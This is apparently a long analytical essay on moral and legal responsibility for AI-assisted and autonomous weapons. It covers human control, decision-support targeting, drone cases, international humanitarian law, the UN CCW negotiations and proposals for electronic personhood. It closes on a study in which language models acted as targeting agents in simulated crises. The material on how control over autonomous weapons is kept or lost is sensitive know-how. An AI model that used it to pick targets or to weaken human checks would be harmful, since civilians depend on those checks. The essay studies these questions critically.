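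The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands the system and its moral significance well enough to be responsible for the outcome. That person need not be fit to make decisions at the time of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to react to a child in the road, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. If she was instead impaired because someone drugged her tea, the responsibility traces back to that person.

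Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, he should check that the cockpit lets him take any action he may need to, such as overriding the system. If he skips the check and later can't override it, he can be responsible for the crash even though he could no longer prevent it. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed him, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers also have a duty to make the check possible.

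### An officer with a minute for each name

Suppose an officer must review 480 names in an eight-hour shift, which gives her a minute for each. The software proposes a man because his phone was in contact with an armed group, but he sold the phone to a baker last week, so a strike that follows the phone would kill the baker. The system tracks the facts if something in it would have prevented that death. The officer need not notice the sale herself if the software rechecks who is using the phone, or if an analyst does so an hour before the strike. But if the analyst assumes the officer checks this and the officer assumes the software does, nobody is checking.

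Her speed also affects how reliable the system is. If 24 of the 480 names are wrong, and she would catch 18 of them with ten minutes per name but only three with one minute, the shorter time raises the number of mistaken approvals from six to 21. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say where between these numbers control ends, and no general theory could determine that point.

When we trace responsibility back to earlier choices, the lieutenant's one-minute limit is a little like the driver's drunkenness, because she cannot judge well at that moment and we have to ask how she came to be in that position. Responsibility traces back to her if she asked for more names to impress her superiors, or to a general if he set the quota after his staff had warned him about the errors. She has something like the pilot's duty to check beforehand, and could report that a minute is too short. But if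 she reports this and is told to carry on, she has far less choice than the driver had.

The worry about speed is now common. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports one such warning from a Washington hearing in September 2026. Poor records make the problem worse. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the US government said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If an army cannot tell whether it used a system, it will struggle to identify the person who should have understood that system.

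### Limits set before launch

Some campaigners hold that a weapon is under control only if a person directs each attack. Unsupervised weapons could never meet this standard, which Wood thinks is too strict. It would also rule out missile defences that must fire before anyone can react, and perhaps munitions that split into several warheads, because nobody can foresee exactly what will be below when the warheads separate.

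Wood also rejects tracking. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F on a day when a colleague who falls ill in cold rooms is due to visit. A smart thermostat that adjusts to how warm Wood feels might even cool the room because he is wearing a thick sweater. The thermostat does not respond to his reason to keep the room warm, yet Wood thinks he controls it and has forgotten about his colleague. Similarly, a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun but uses it with gross negligence.

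These examples show that we can be responsible for devices that track none of our reasons. They are a weaker objection to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, which applies tracking to people and devices together and could still trace the colleague's illness back to Wood. The dispute is partly about what "meaningful" should mean. In Wood's sense, we can tell the people the bullets fall on that the gun was under meaningful human control. This identifies someone to blame, but it doesn't give the reassurance most people want from the phrase.

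Wood's positive argument is stronger. He borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks responsibility requires people only in the policy loop. For example, a commander might want to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square with a drone that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations but can't tell them from bulldozers. She can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it at night when farmers are at home, and set it to switch off after an hour. She can also require matching readings from several sensors, or load a list of markings that identify targets the drone must never attack.

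Each limit rules out some mistakes, and the commander remains responsible for the mistakes she knowingly risks. Wood adds that she must be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He assumes that armies are trying to obey the law, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

Limiting the area where a weapon can attack does little by itself. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers without a human in the loop attacked near Bakhmut about two years before the article. He quotes their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. If so, the operators selected an area and not particular soldiers, which would make the drones autonomous under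 the Pentagon's definition. The limit on area would protect civilians only if somebody had good reason to believe there were none inside it.

### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has already decided. People hand over the decision itself to "will-offloading" systems. His main example of the second kind is decision support software, which cannot fire at anything but makes a recommendation before an officer has formed her own view. Once she trusts the software more than her own judgment, she may end up merely carrying out its recommendations. An officer who approves every target could therefore have less control than a commander whose drones hunt unsupervised.

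This view reverses the usual assumption that having a human in the loop is safer. It seems right about some officers and commanders, but whether it holds depends more on how they work than on which system they use. For example, a commander can launch a drone with the factory settings, and an officer can compare every recommendation with a recent photograph. Wood accepts that design and training affect how far people defer to a system, and he presents the distinction as only a first look.

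He also considers the objection that a senior officer who sets the parameters for a target list does the same thing as a commander who sets them for a drone. He replies that the commander has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas users of decision support come in after the software has produced its answer. But he is comparing the commander with the junior officer who reads the list. The senior officer also decides in advance, for example how much doubt to accept about each name, and could think this through as carefully as the commander does.

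### A civilian who arrives after launch

Limits set before launch depend on what people know or expect at the time. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* quotes Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who points out that civilians can enter the area later and that combatants can surrender or be wounded. Suppose the commander has searched the grid square, found only tanks, and released the drone for an hour. Forty minutes later a farmer drives in to rescue his animals, and the drone destroys his tractor.

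Wood would say that the commander was still in control. He compares such cases to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that there may be civilians inside. Both knowingly take a risk, but the drone gives the situation much more time to change. If civilian vehicles enter the square at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

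1 − e^(−t/10)

The risk is about 0.01 percent in the four seconds before a grenade explodes, 1 percent in six minutes, 9.5 percent in an hour and 45 percent in six hours. The commander needs to know roughly how much traffic there is to know what risk she is taking. Wood agrees that precautions should be more extensive the longer the time between launch and impact.

If farmers had driven into the square at the same hour on each of the last three nights, the commander was careless. If nobody had been there for a month, she may have taken a reasonable risk. She must still explain the death, but it could be unfair to blame her. It also matters whether she could have kept a radio link and called off the attack. Wood shows that a person can be responsible without supervising a weapon, but not that an army may give up supervision that could save lives. He says he is not arguing in favour of such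 weapons.

Surrender is harder to handle, because a soldier who surrenders stays in the same place and may still look like the same type of target. Wood mostly discusses anti-tank weapons, for which the problem is less common, though tank crews surrender too. His limits seem to work best for weapons that attack objects in places where few people go, and worst for weapons that target soldiers on foot.

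The Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 is a partial test of his argument. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, operators sent the drone towards a petrol station and its software chose what to attack there, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian officials said the recovered code showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack. This is better evidence of the drone's autonomy than its missing antenna. The drone missed and exploded near three civilians. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that they were running for shelter, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

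The operators had limited both the destination and the type of target, and they should clearly answer for the deaths, because anyone who sends an armed drone to a petrol station in a city can expect people to be nearby. Wood therefore seems right that people can remain responsible for a weapon they are not supervising. But the limits did not protect the three people who died, because the operators had sent the drone to a place where civilians were likely to be. The case is weaker evidence about whether machines choose targets well, since the drone killed these people by missing its target, which can also happen when a drone is steered by hand.

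### From control to command

Some researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command". They want people to direct machines through orders given in advance instead of controlling each action. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" stating what a system may do while nobody can intervene.

To prepare the directive, the commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow the simulation down for a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, and speed it up for an undersea drone that does almost nothing for days. The directive sets out the permitted missions and conditions, the risks the commander accepts, the behaviour the manufacturer must answer for, and what the system must record for later review.

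Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients can write directives listing the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. She admits these directives have a poor record, partly because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. She hopes machines will be easier to plan for, since engineers can restrict what they do. But a commander also faces an enemy who is trying to make the plan fail. And patients decide about their own lives, whereas the people a weapon may kill have no say in the commander's directive.

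The medical comparison offers a useful test, which is whether the person was properly informed. A patient's refusal may not be valid if doctors misled him, and Devitt thinks a commander who saw only selected facts was not free enough to be morally responsible for what she signed. We therefore can't infer much from her signature unless we know what she was told.

Hepworth and colleagues instead extend mission command to machines, which would choose how to act within the commander's stated intent. They argue that this resolves the conflict between speed and control, because nobody has to approve each action. The approach should also keep working when an enemy jams the communications link.

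Their own comparison of machines with the principles of mission command gives reason for doubt. It rates machines as competent and able to accept risk, but only partly able to share an understanding of the problem, follow a commander's intent or show disciplined initiative, and unable to take part in mutual trust. A lieutenant ordered to stop all traffic over a bridge can let a bus full of refugees through because she understands the order's purpose, and she answers for that choice. A machine that only partly understands the purpose might fire on the bus, and the responsibility she would have borne then goes back to the commander.

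*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes being able to change those goals. People can have control at one level and lack it at another. A commander who sends 20 drones to keep tanks off a road may control what happens on the road without controlling which tank each drone attacks. But if the tanks leave, buses arrive and she has no link to the drones, she loses control of the road too, because she can neither see the change nor give the drones a new goal.

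Meaningful human command therefore mostly moves the conflict between speed and human control from the attack to the preparation. This is a gain if people can prepare without hurrying, as they can for a ship's missile defences. It helps less if the enemy keeps adapting. If a directive takes two weeks to prepare and the enemy changes its decoys every ten days, the directive will be out of date before anyone signs it. The commander will then be tempted to cut the simulations short, much as others are tempted to cut the officer's review. A hurried directive might also set the threshold at which a weapon fires without further decision.

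### "80 per cent probability of enemy military vehicle"

Many soldiers will still have to decide during the fighting, with a machine's estimate in front of them. Spreen imagines a soldier in a command vehicle, surrounded by screens, who sees the message "80 per cent probability of enemy military vehicle". He has to decide whether to order an attack, and the detected vehicle may be carrying refugees.

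The soldier cannot tell from the message what the 80 percent is based on. Devitt gives a similar example, in which a ground robot reports 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck. This figure measures how well the sensor data fit the robot's model. The enemy may have put out cardboard wheels to fool the robot, or fog may be making every vehicle look like a truck.

Even a well-tested figure depends on how common enemy vehicles are. Suppose the software's 80 percent was accurate in trials where half of the vehicles were military. Its reading then multiplied the odds that a vehicle was military by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. On a road where only one vehicle in ten is military, the same reading raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. Near the front, where nine in ten are military, it gives 97 percent. Unless the software takes account of the local traffic, the soldier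 sees 80 percent on both roads. Spreen wants armies to standardise what such percentages mean, which would help, but the soldier would still need to know how much of the traffic on his road was military.

He could also put off the decision. Spreen suggests he might send a drone, repeat the identification or ask other observers. But the enemy has probably noticed him too, and even deciding to wait takes time.

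The comparison of expected harms used to set a firing threshold also shows roughly when waiting is worthwhile. Let M be the harm if an enemy vehicle escapes or attacks, and suppose that killing the refugees would be twice as bad. If the 80 percent is right, the expected harm is 0.2 × 2M = 0.4M from shooting and 0.8M from letting the vehicle go. Suppose a drone can identify the vehicle with certainty in two minutes, and let q be the chance that an enemy vehicle would escape or attack before then. The expected harm of waiting is 0.8qM, which is less than that of shooting if q is below one half. The soldier should therefore wait unless an enemy vehicle would probably escape or attack within those two minutes. He has to estimate that chance separately, because the 80 percent is only the probability that the vehicle is an enemy's.

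Spreen examines the case in light of *Innere Führung*, or "inner leadership", the German armed forces' doctrine of leadership and conduct, which was a response to the totalitarian state and the crimes of the Second World War. The doctrine describes the soldier as a "citizen in uniform" who follows orders but also judges them, and German law allows him to disobey an order that violates human dignity. Its moral purpose is to give every soldier an inner rule that stops him from committing war crimes.

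Such a rule is useless to a soldier who thinks there is nothing for him to stop. Spreen relies on Luhmann's distinction between action and experience. We treat an event as someone's action if we attribute it to his choice, and as his experience if we attribute it to the world around him. A soldier shut in with his screens may come to see himself as a small part of a large system, and the shot as something that happened while he was on duty. *Innere Führung* requires both him and others to see it as his own act. Otherwise, others could not ask him to justify the shot or expect him to refuse an unlawful one. This expectation is normative, and the army should not drop it just because the software is usually right.

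But an army can't give soldiers control by teaching them to feel responsible. If the soldier has no drone to send and nobody to ask, he may blame himself for a decision that the vehicle's designers had largely made for him. Spreen therefore asks for training as well as the right attitude, including moral routines that soldiers practise beforehand and confidence that their decisions matter. That confidence is justified only if a soldier can hold fire at 80 percent without being punished.

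### A veteran's case for human judgement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) defends human judgement with the story of his own worst mistake. In August 2009, his US Army Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

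He concludes that people must keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context to tell which. Software only compares the image with patterns it has learned. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He accepts that software might have helped him by combining the reports and flagging contradictions. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

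The story is an odd choice for this argument because the judgement that failed was human, even though Ramos had experienced men and several sources of information. It does not show that a machine would have done worse. His claim that more data and computing power cannot solve the problem needs testing, for example by comparing how soldiers and software judge scenes like the one with the child.

The story is better evidence for what it takes to be responsible. Ramos could weigh the reports, could have held fire, and understood what a mistake would mean. So the decision was his, even if every report pointed the same way and blaming him would be unfair. After the baker's death, the officer with 480 names could also tell her commander that the decision was hers, but that would be at most half true if he was the one who gave her a minute for each name.

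## What the law expects, and from whom

If the family of the baker, who died because he had bought a suspect's phone, want a court to deal with his death, they have to look for a person or a state that broke a rule, because no court can try the software that proposed him as a target. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on states, other parties to a conflict and individual people. The Nuremberg tribunal wrote in 1946 that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and governments have so far taken the same view of machines. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), describes the law as binding states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines".

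### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Identifying a target is only part of deciding whether to attack it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that armed forces must also distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties in the most detail. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Iran, Israel and Türkiye have not, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules.

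Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a school qualifies only if, for example, troops are using it. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school is not in military use. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023.

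The protocol sets no numerical limit on doubt. An army that lets software nominate anyone who scores above 80 percent has therefore made a legal judgement, even if an engineer chose the number and no lawyer saw it.

The rule of proportionality covers civilians who are not the target. It forbids commanders to launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If a real fighter had been staying above the bakery, commanders would have had to weigh the military advantage of killing him against the likely deaths of the people downstairs. The rule doesn't help the baker much, because he was the target. The rules on distinction and precautions cover the risk of choosing the wrong man.

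Hehir objects that commanders assess proportionality one strike at a time, so if one strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 civilians without anyone breaking the rule. Her arithmetic is right, and software makes the problem more pressing by supplying targets faster. But the example assumes that each strike brings enough military advantage to justify ten deaths. That may no longer be true after the first few hundred strikes, and a commander who then kept using the original estimate would be misapplying the rule.

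The rules on precautions apply most closely to what went wrong for the baker. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A ship's crew with 50 seconds to stop a missile can verify very little. The general who wanted 480 names reviewed in one shift was under no such pressure, and it would be strange if he could make proper checks infeasible by setting a high quota.

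Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Once a drone has lost its link, the person who launched it can no longer learn this. When the farmer drives his tractor into the grid square, the commander has arguably not broken this rule, because she does not know he is there. It is more useful to ask whether she could have used a drone with a working link, since the choice of weapon is itself a precaution.

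### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of the protocol requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A drone that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers might be lawful to use in an empty desert but not in a town. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

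States review their own weapons. No international body checks the results, and states rarely publish them. A lenient reviewer might approve almost anything. Still, a careful review can stop a bad weapon before it harms anyone, while a criminal trial comes only afterwards.

Learning systems are a problem for these reviews because a weapon that lawyers approved in January may select targets differently in June. The experts' draft of December 2025 would have had states review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon selects targets, and ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. Neither provision seems to have survived. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial, machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, France lists both subjects among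 those missing from the final text. The American delegate said the experts had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision support systems. Software that proposes targets is not a weapon, though it could count as a means or method of warfare. If an army treats it as office software, nobody may review it. A useful review would also have to test the software with the people who will use it, at the speed they will work in practice. In Douer and Meyer's study, weak students using an accurate system did worse than the system did alone, and a test of the software by itself would have missed this.

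### Who answers for the baker's death

The family's most promising route is a claim against the state. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whether they use a rifle or a database. Attributing the strike to the state does not require finding out which officer was careless.

However, the family still has to show that the strike broke a rule. If the army did everything feasible and killed the baker anyway, the state can argue that it owes them nothing. The family would also have trouble finding a court to hear the claim. States are generally immune in other countries' courts from lawsuits over their armed forces' conduct, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran brought a case there over the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. The two governments settled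 it in 1996, and no court decided whether the attack was unlawful. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

The officer who approved the strike could in principle face trial for a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Prosecutors must normally prove both intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about the facts rules out guilt if it means that the accused lacked either. The officer believed that the phone belonged to a fighter, so she did not intend to attack a civilian, even if she should have checked.

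Some courts have accepted less than this. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. It held that recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a serious risk, could be enough, but negligence could not.

An American attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, shows how this mental element can determine whether a violation counts as a war crime. In October 2015 a gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital and killed 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. Military investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that this did not amount to a war crime because they had not meant to hit a hospital. The armed forces disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

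Software makes the question of knowledge harder, because people can learn from error rates that they will make mistakes without learning which decisions are mistaken. At a minute per name, the officer wrongly approves 21 of her 480 names, so each approval has about a 4.4 percent chance of being a mistake. She can honestly believe that each man is probably a fighter, even though anyone who knows the error rates can predict roughly how many approvals in the shift will be wrong.

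This probably does not amount to intent to attack civilians, because courts normally look at what the accused believed about a particular attack. Recklessness seems a better description, especially of the general, who set the quota after his staff had warned him about the errors. But courts have rarely had to rule on mistakes that someone could predict only statistically.

Prosecutors might instead charge the general under the doctrine of command responsibility. An ICC prosecutor would have to show that he had effective control over his forces, that he knew or should have known they were committing or about to commit crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them punished. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, and it seems to fit a general who ignored reports that the software was unreliable.

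The general can be held responsible as a commander only if his subordinates committed a crime. He is therefore not responsible in this way if the officer made an honest mistake, which is not a crime, or if the drone selected the baker by itself, because a drone cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors could still charthe general with a crime of his own if he knew the weapon would attack civilians. Legislators could also create an offence of recklessly deploying an unreliable weapon, which would not depend on anyone else's guilt.

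A commander may also escape conviction because he could not have done more. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba of responsibility for his troops' crimes, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to control forces in another country. A general ordered to use a system might similarly argue that he had no access to its code.

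Outside the ICC, national military courts can punish lesser offences, such as dereliction of duty, for which negligence may be enough. This matters for the Minab school strike because neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the ICC. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that finding is not a criminal conviction, which would require much stronger proof.

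All these routes depend on evidence. The US government said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq. As a state, the US is responsible for the strikes either way, but the missing information makes it harder to show what precautions were possible. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice allowed a state more room to rely on circumstantial evidence when another state had exclusive control of the place where events occurred. By analogy, judges might draw conclusions from an army's failure to explain its targeting.

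Criminal courts are less able to do this, because they must give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Without a log, prosecutors may not be able to show whether the officer saw a warning about the phone, or whether the general received the error rates. An army that keeps poor records thus protects its people from prosecution, but it also leaves the innocent ones unable to prove that they did their job properly. A duty to record which systems contributed to a strike, and what each reviewer saw, would address this problem more directly than declaring again that humans remain responsible.

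### What the UN's experts agreed

Governments have made such declarations for years. The UN's expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's member states decided to set up the group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The draft of December 2025 repeated this and added that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines either, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Box V* (2026).

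The principle prevents a state from blaming the algorithm when it answers the baker's family. But it still allows both the officer and the general to be acquitted and the state to refuse to pay.

On September 4, 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the agreed elements to the preparatory meeting as follows:

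- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- an affirmation that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, with measures for exercising them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and anticipated effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

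The group did not decide whether these elements would go into a treaty or something weaker. According to another unofficial UN transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to create no new legal obligations, and that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct human control.

In the same session, held hours before adoption, in den Bosch explained that the group understood the characterisation to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A specific group of targets means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. This is close to the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks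 and a model of tank. But the emphasis on capability may make the group's characterisation broader. A drone that can choose its own targets seems to count as autonomous even if an operator chooses them all, whereas the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous when used that way.

Several governments were unhappy with what the group had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama wanted practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and France said the group still had to discuss how to put accountability into practice. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. If that requirement had applied to every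 target, it would have left weapons little autonomy, which may help explain why they opposed it.

Even the stronger draft would probably not have applied to the baker's death, because a person approved him as a target and the software that proposed him could not fire. The elements cover weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so a treaty modelled on them would leave most decision support systems governed only by the general rules.

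### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from November 16 for their Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Supporters of a treaty wanted to start negotiations immediately. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). They argued that after more than a decade of discussion, governments already knew what the protocol should contain. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiations.

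Support was broad, but the published counts measure different things. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining treaty talks does, and an "instrument" need not be binding. RBC-Ukraine, summarising the *Guardian*, reports that more than 100 states pressed for new law at the conference, while Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement.

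The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty. In an August working paper (ICRC, 2026), it recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. A weapon could then target tanks but not buildings that are military only because troops are using them, the targets for which an out-of-date record is most dangerous. The ICRC also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it contrasts them with a bullet, whose path the shooter can predict.

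Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that there are no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or bans. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that such weapons could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that human control was important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

The United States praised the experts' text in September and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply. It wanted a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. In November it opposed a binding agreement, as did Russia, according to a Swiss broadcaster cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

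Decisions under the CCW require consensus, so a single state can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate weakened overnight. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and his account of closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. He blames both Russia and the United States, whereas diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had deliberately stalled while the American delegation looked for a compromise.

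Under the final mandate, states have two years to develop an instrument by consensus. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

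Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more than dropping "negotiate", because the mandate no longer specifies what the instrument should do. The conference's president still expects the talks to clarify which weapons can be prohibited and which can only be regulated. But Russia and the United States can reject any answer in 2028, as they could in 2026.

Treaty supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa and India warned in September against splitting the talks. A separate treaty could be stricter and quicker to negotiate, but it would not bind the powers that refuse to join. It might still influence them, for example if their allies refused to host weapons it banned.

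If existing law is sufficient, as Russia argues, then Russia should support better enforcement of it. The duty to verify a target already exists, but the baker's family lack a court and a record of what happened, and often cannot prove intent. A treaty that only restated the three general rules would not solve any of these problems.

### Could the software be the defendant?

Some lawyers have proposed giving software a legal status of its own. Legal personality does not require a mind. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property, make contracts and appear in court, and legislators could in principle do the same for a program.

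In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution concerned civil liability and was not binding. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

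In 2018, the German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed giving software agents only the legal capacities needed to deal with particular risks. He rejected full legal personality because the agents act in the interests of the people and companies that use them. He argued that if a software agent makes a decision that would be wrongful for a human assistant, the company using it should pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistake. When people and software work together too closely for anyone to separate their contributions, the whole association should count as the actor. He also proposed a common fund for damage from many interconnected programs.

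If software is only a tool, the injured person may have to prove that a human was careless, and perhaps nobody was. Teubner's rule solves this problem by treating the software's decision as wrongful, so the company pays even if all its employees took proper care.

A similar rule could help in war, where a state might otherwise avoid paying by showing that its officers did everything feasible. But states could adopt such a rule without making weapons legal persons. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million Canadian dollars. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons would compensate the baker's family without anyone having to decide what kind of thing the weapon is.

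One party can pay compensation for another's mistake, and a victim's family loses nothing if the money comes from an insurer. Criminal guilt can't be transferred in this way. An insurer cannot serve a commander's prison sentence, and an officer does not become guilty of murder because her government has set up a fund. Criminal courts convict people for what they did and what they intended or knew. Making a weapon a legal person would not give it intention or knowledge, or make a prison sentence mean anything to it.

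Some countries convict companies of crimes even though companies aren't human, but such a conviction works through the people behind the company. Its managers' knowledge can count as the company's, and a fine reduces its owners' wealth. A drone has no owner except the state that sent it, so a fine would only take money that the state had set aside for the purpose. The International Criminal Court tries only natural persons. The greatest danger of electronic personality in war is that officers and manufacturers could try to avoid blame by pointing to a machine that had already been convicted.

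### Building the rules into the machine

Although a machine cannot break the law in a legal sense, it might help people follow it. In the 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into weapons, a component that would block any strike that violated rules derived from the law of war.

Legal rules are easiest to build into software when a computer can check whether they are being followed. Engineers can stop a weapon from firing at coordinates on a list of hospitals, though the list must be up to date. Proportionality is much harder to program. Software can estimate that a strike would kill four civilians, but there is no agreed scale for comparing four deaths with the capture of a bridge. The bridge's value depends on what the commander is trying to do, and the law does not define "excessive" harm numerically. If programmers choose a number anyway,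 they make the judgement for every commander who uses the system.

Language models seem more flexible, because developers can give them legal rules in ordinary words. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 chose targets. The models acted as agents in 90 simulated crises, set in three regions and lasting several turns. Drinkall measured how often they chose civilian and dual-use targets, and scored the simulated civilian casualties from their strikes.

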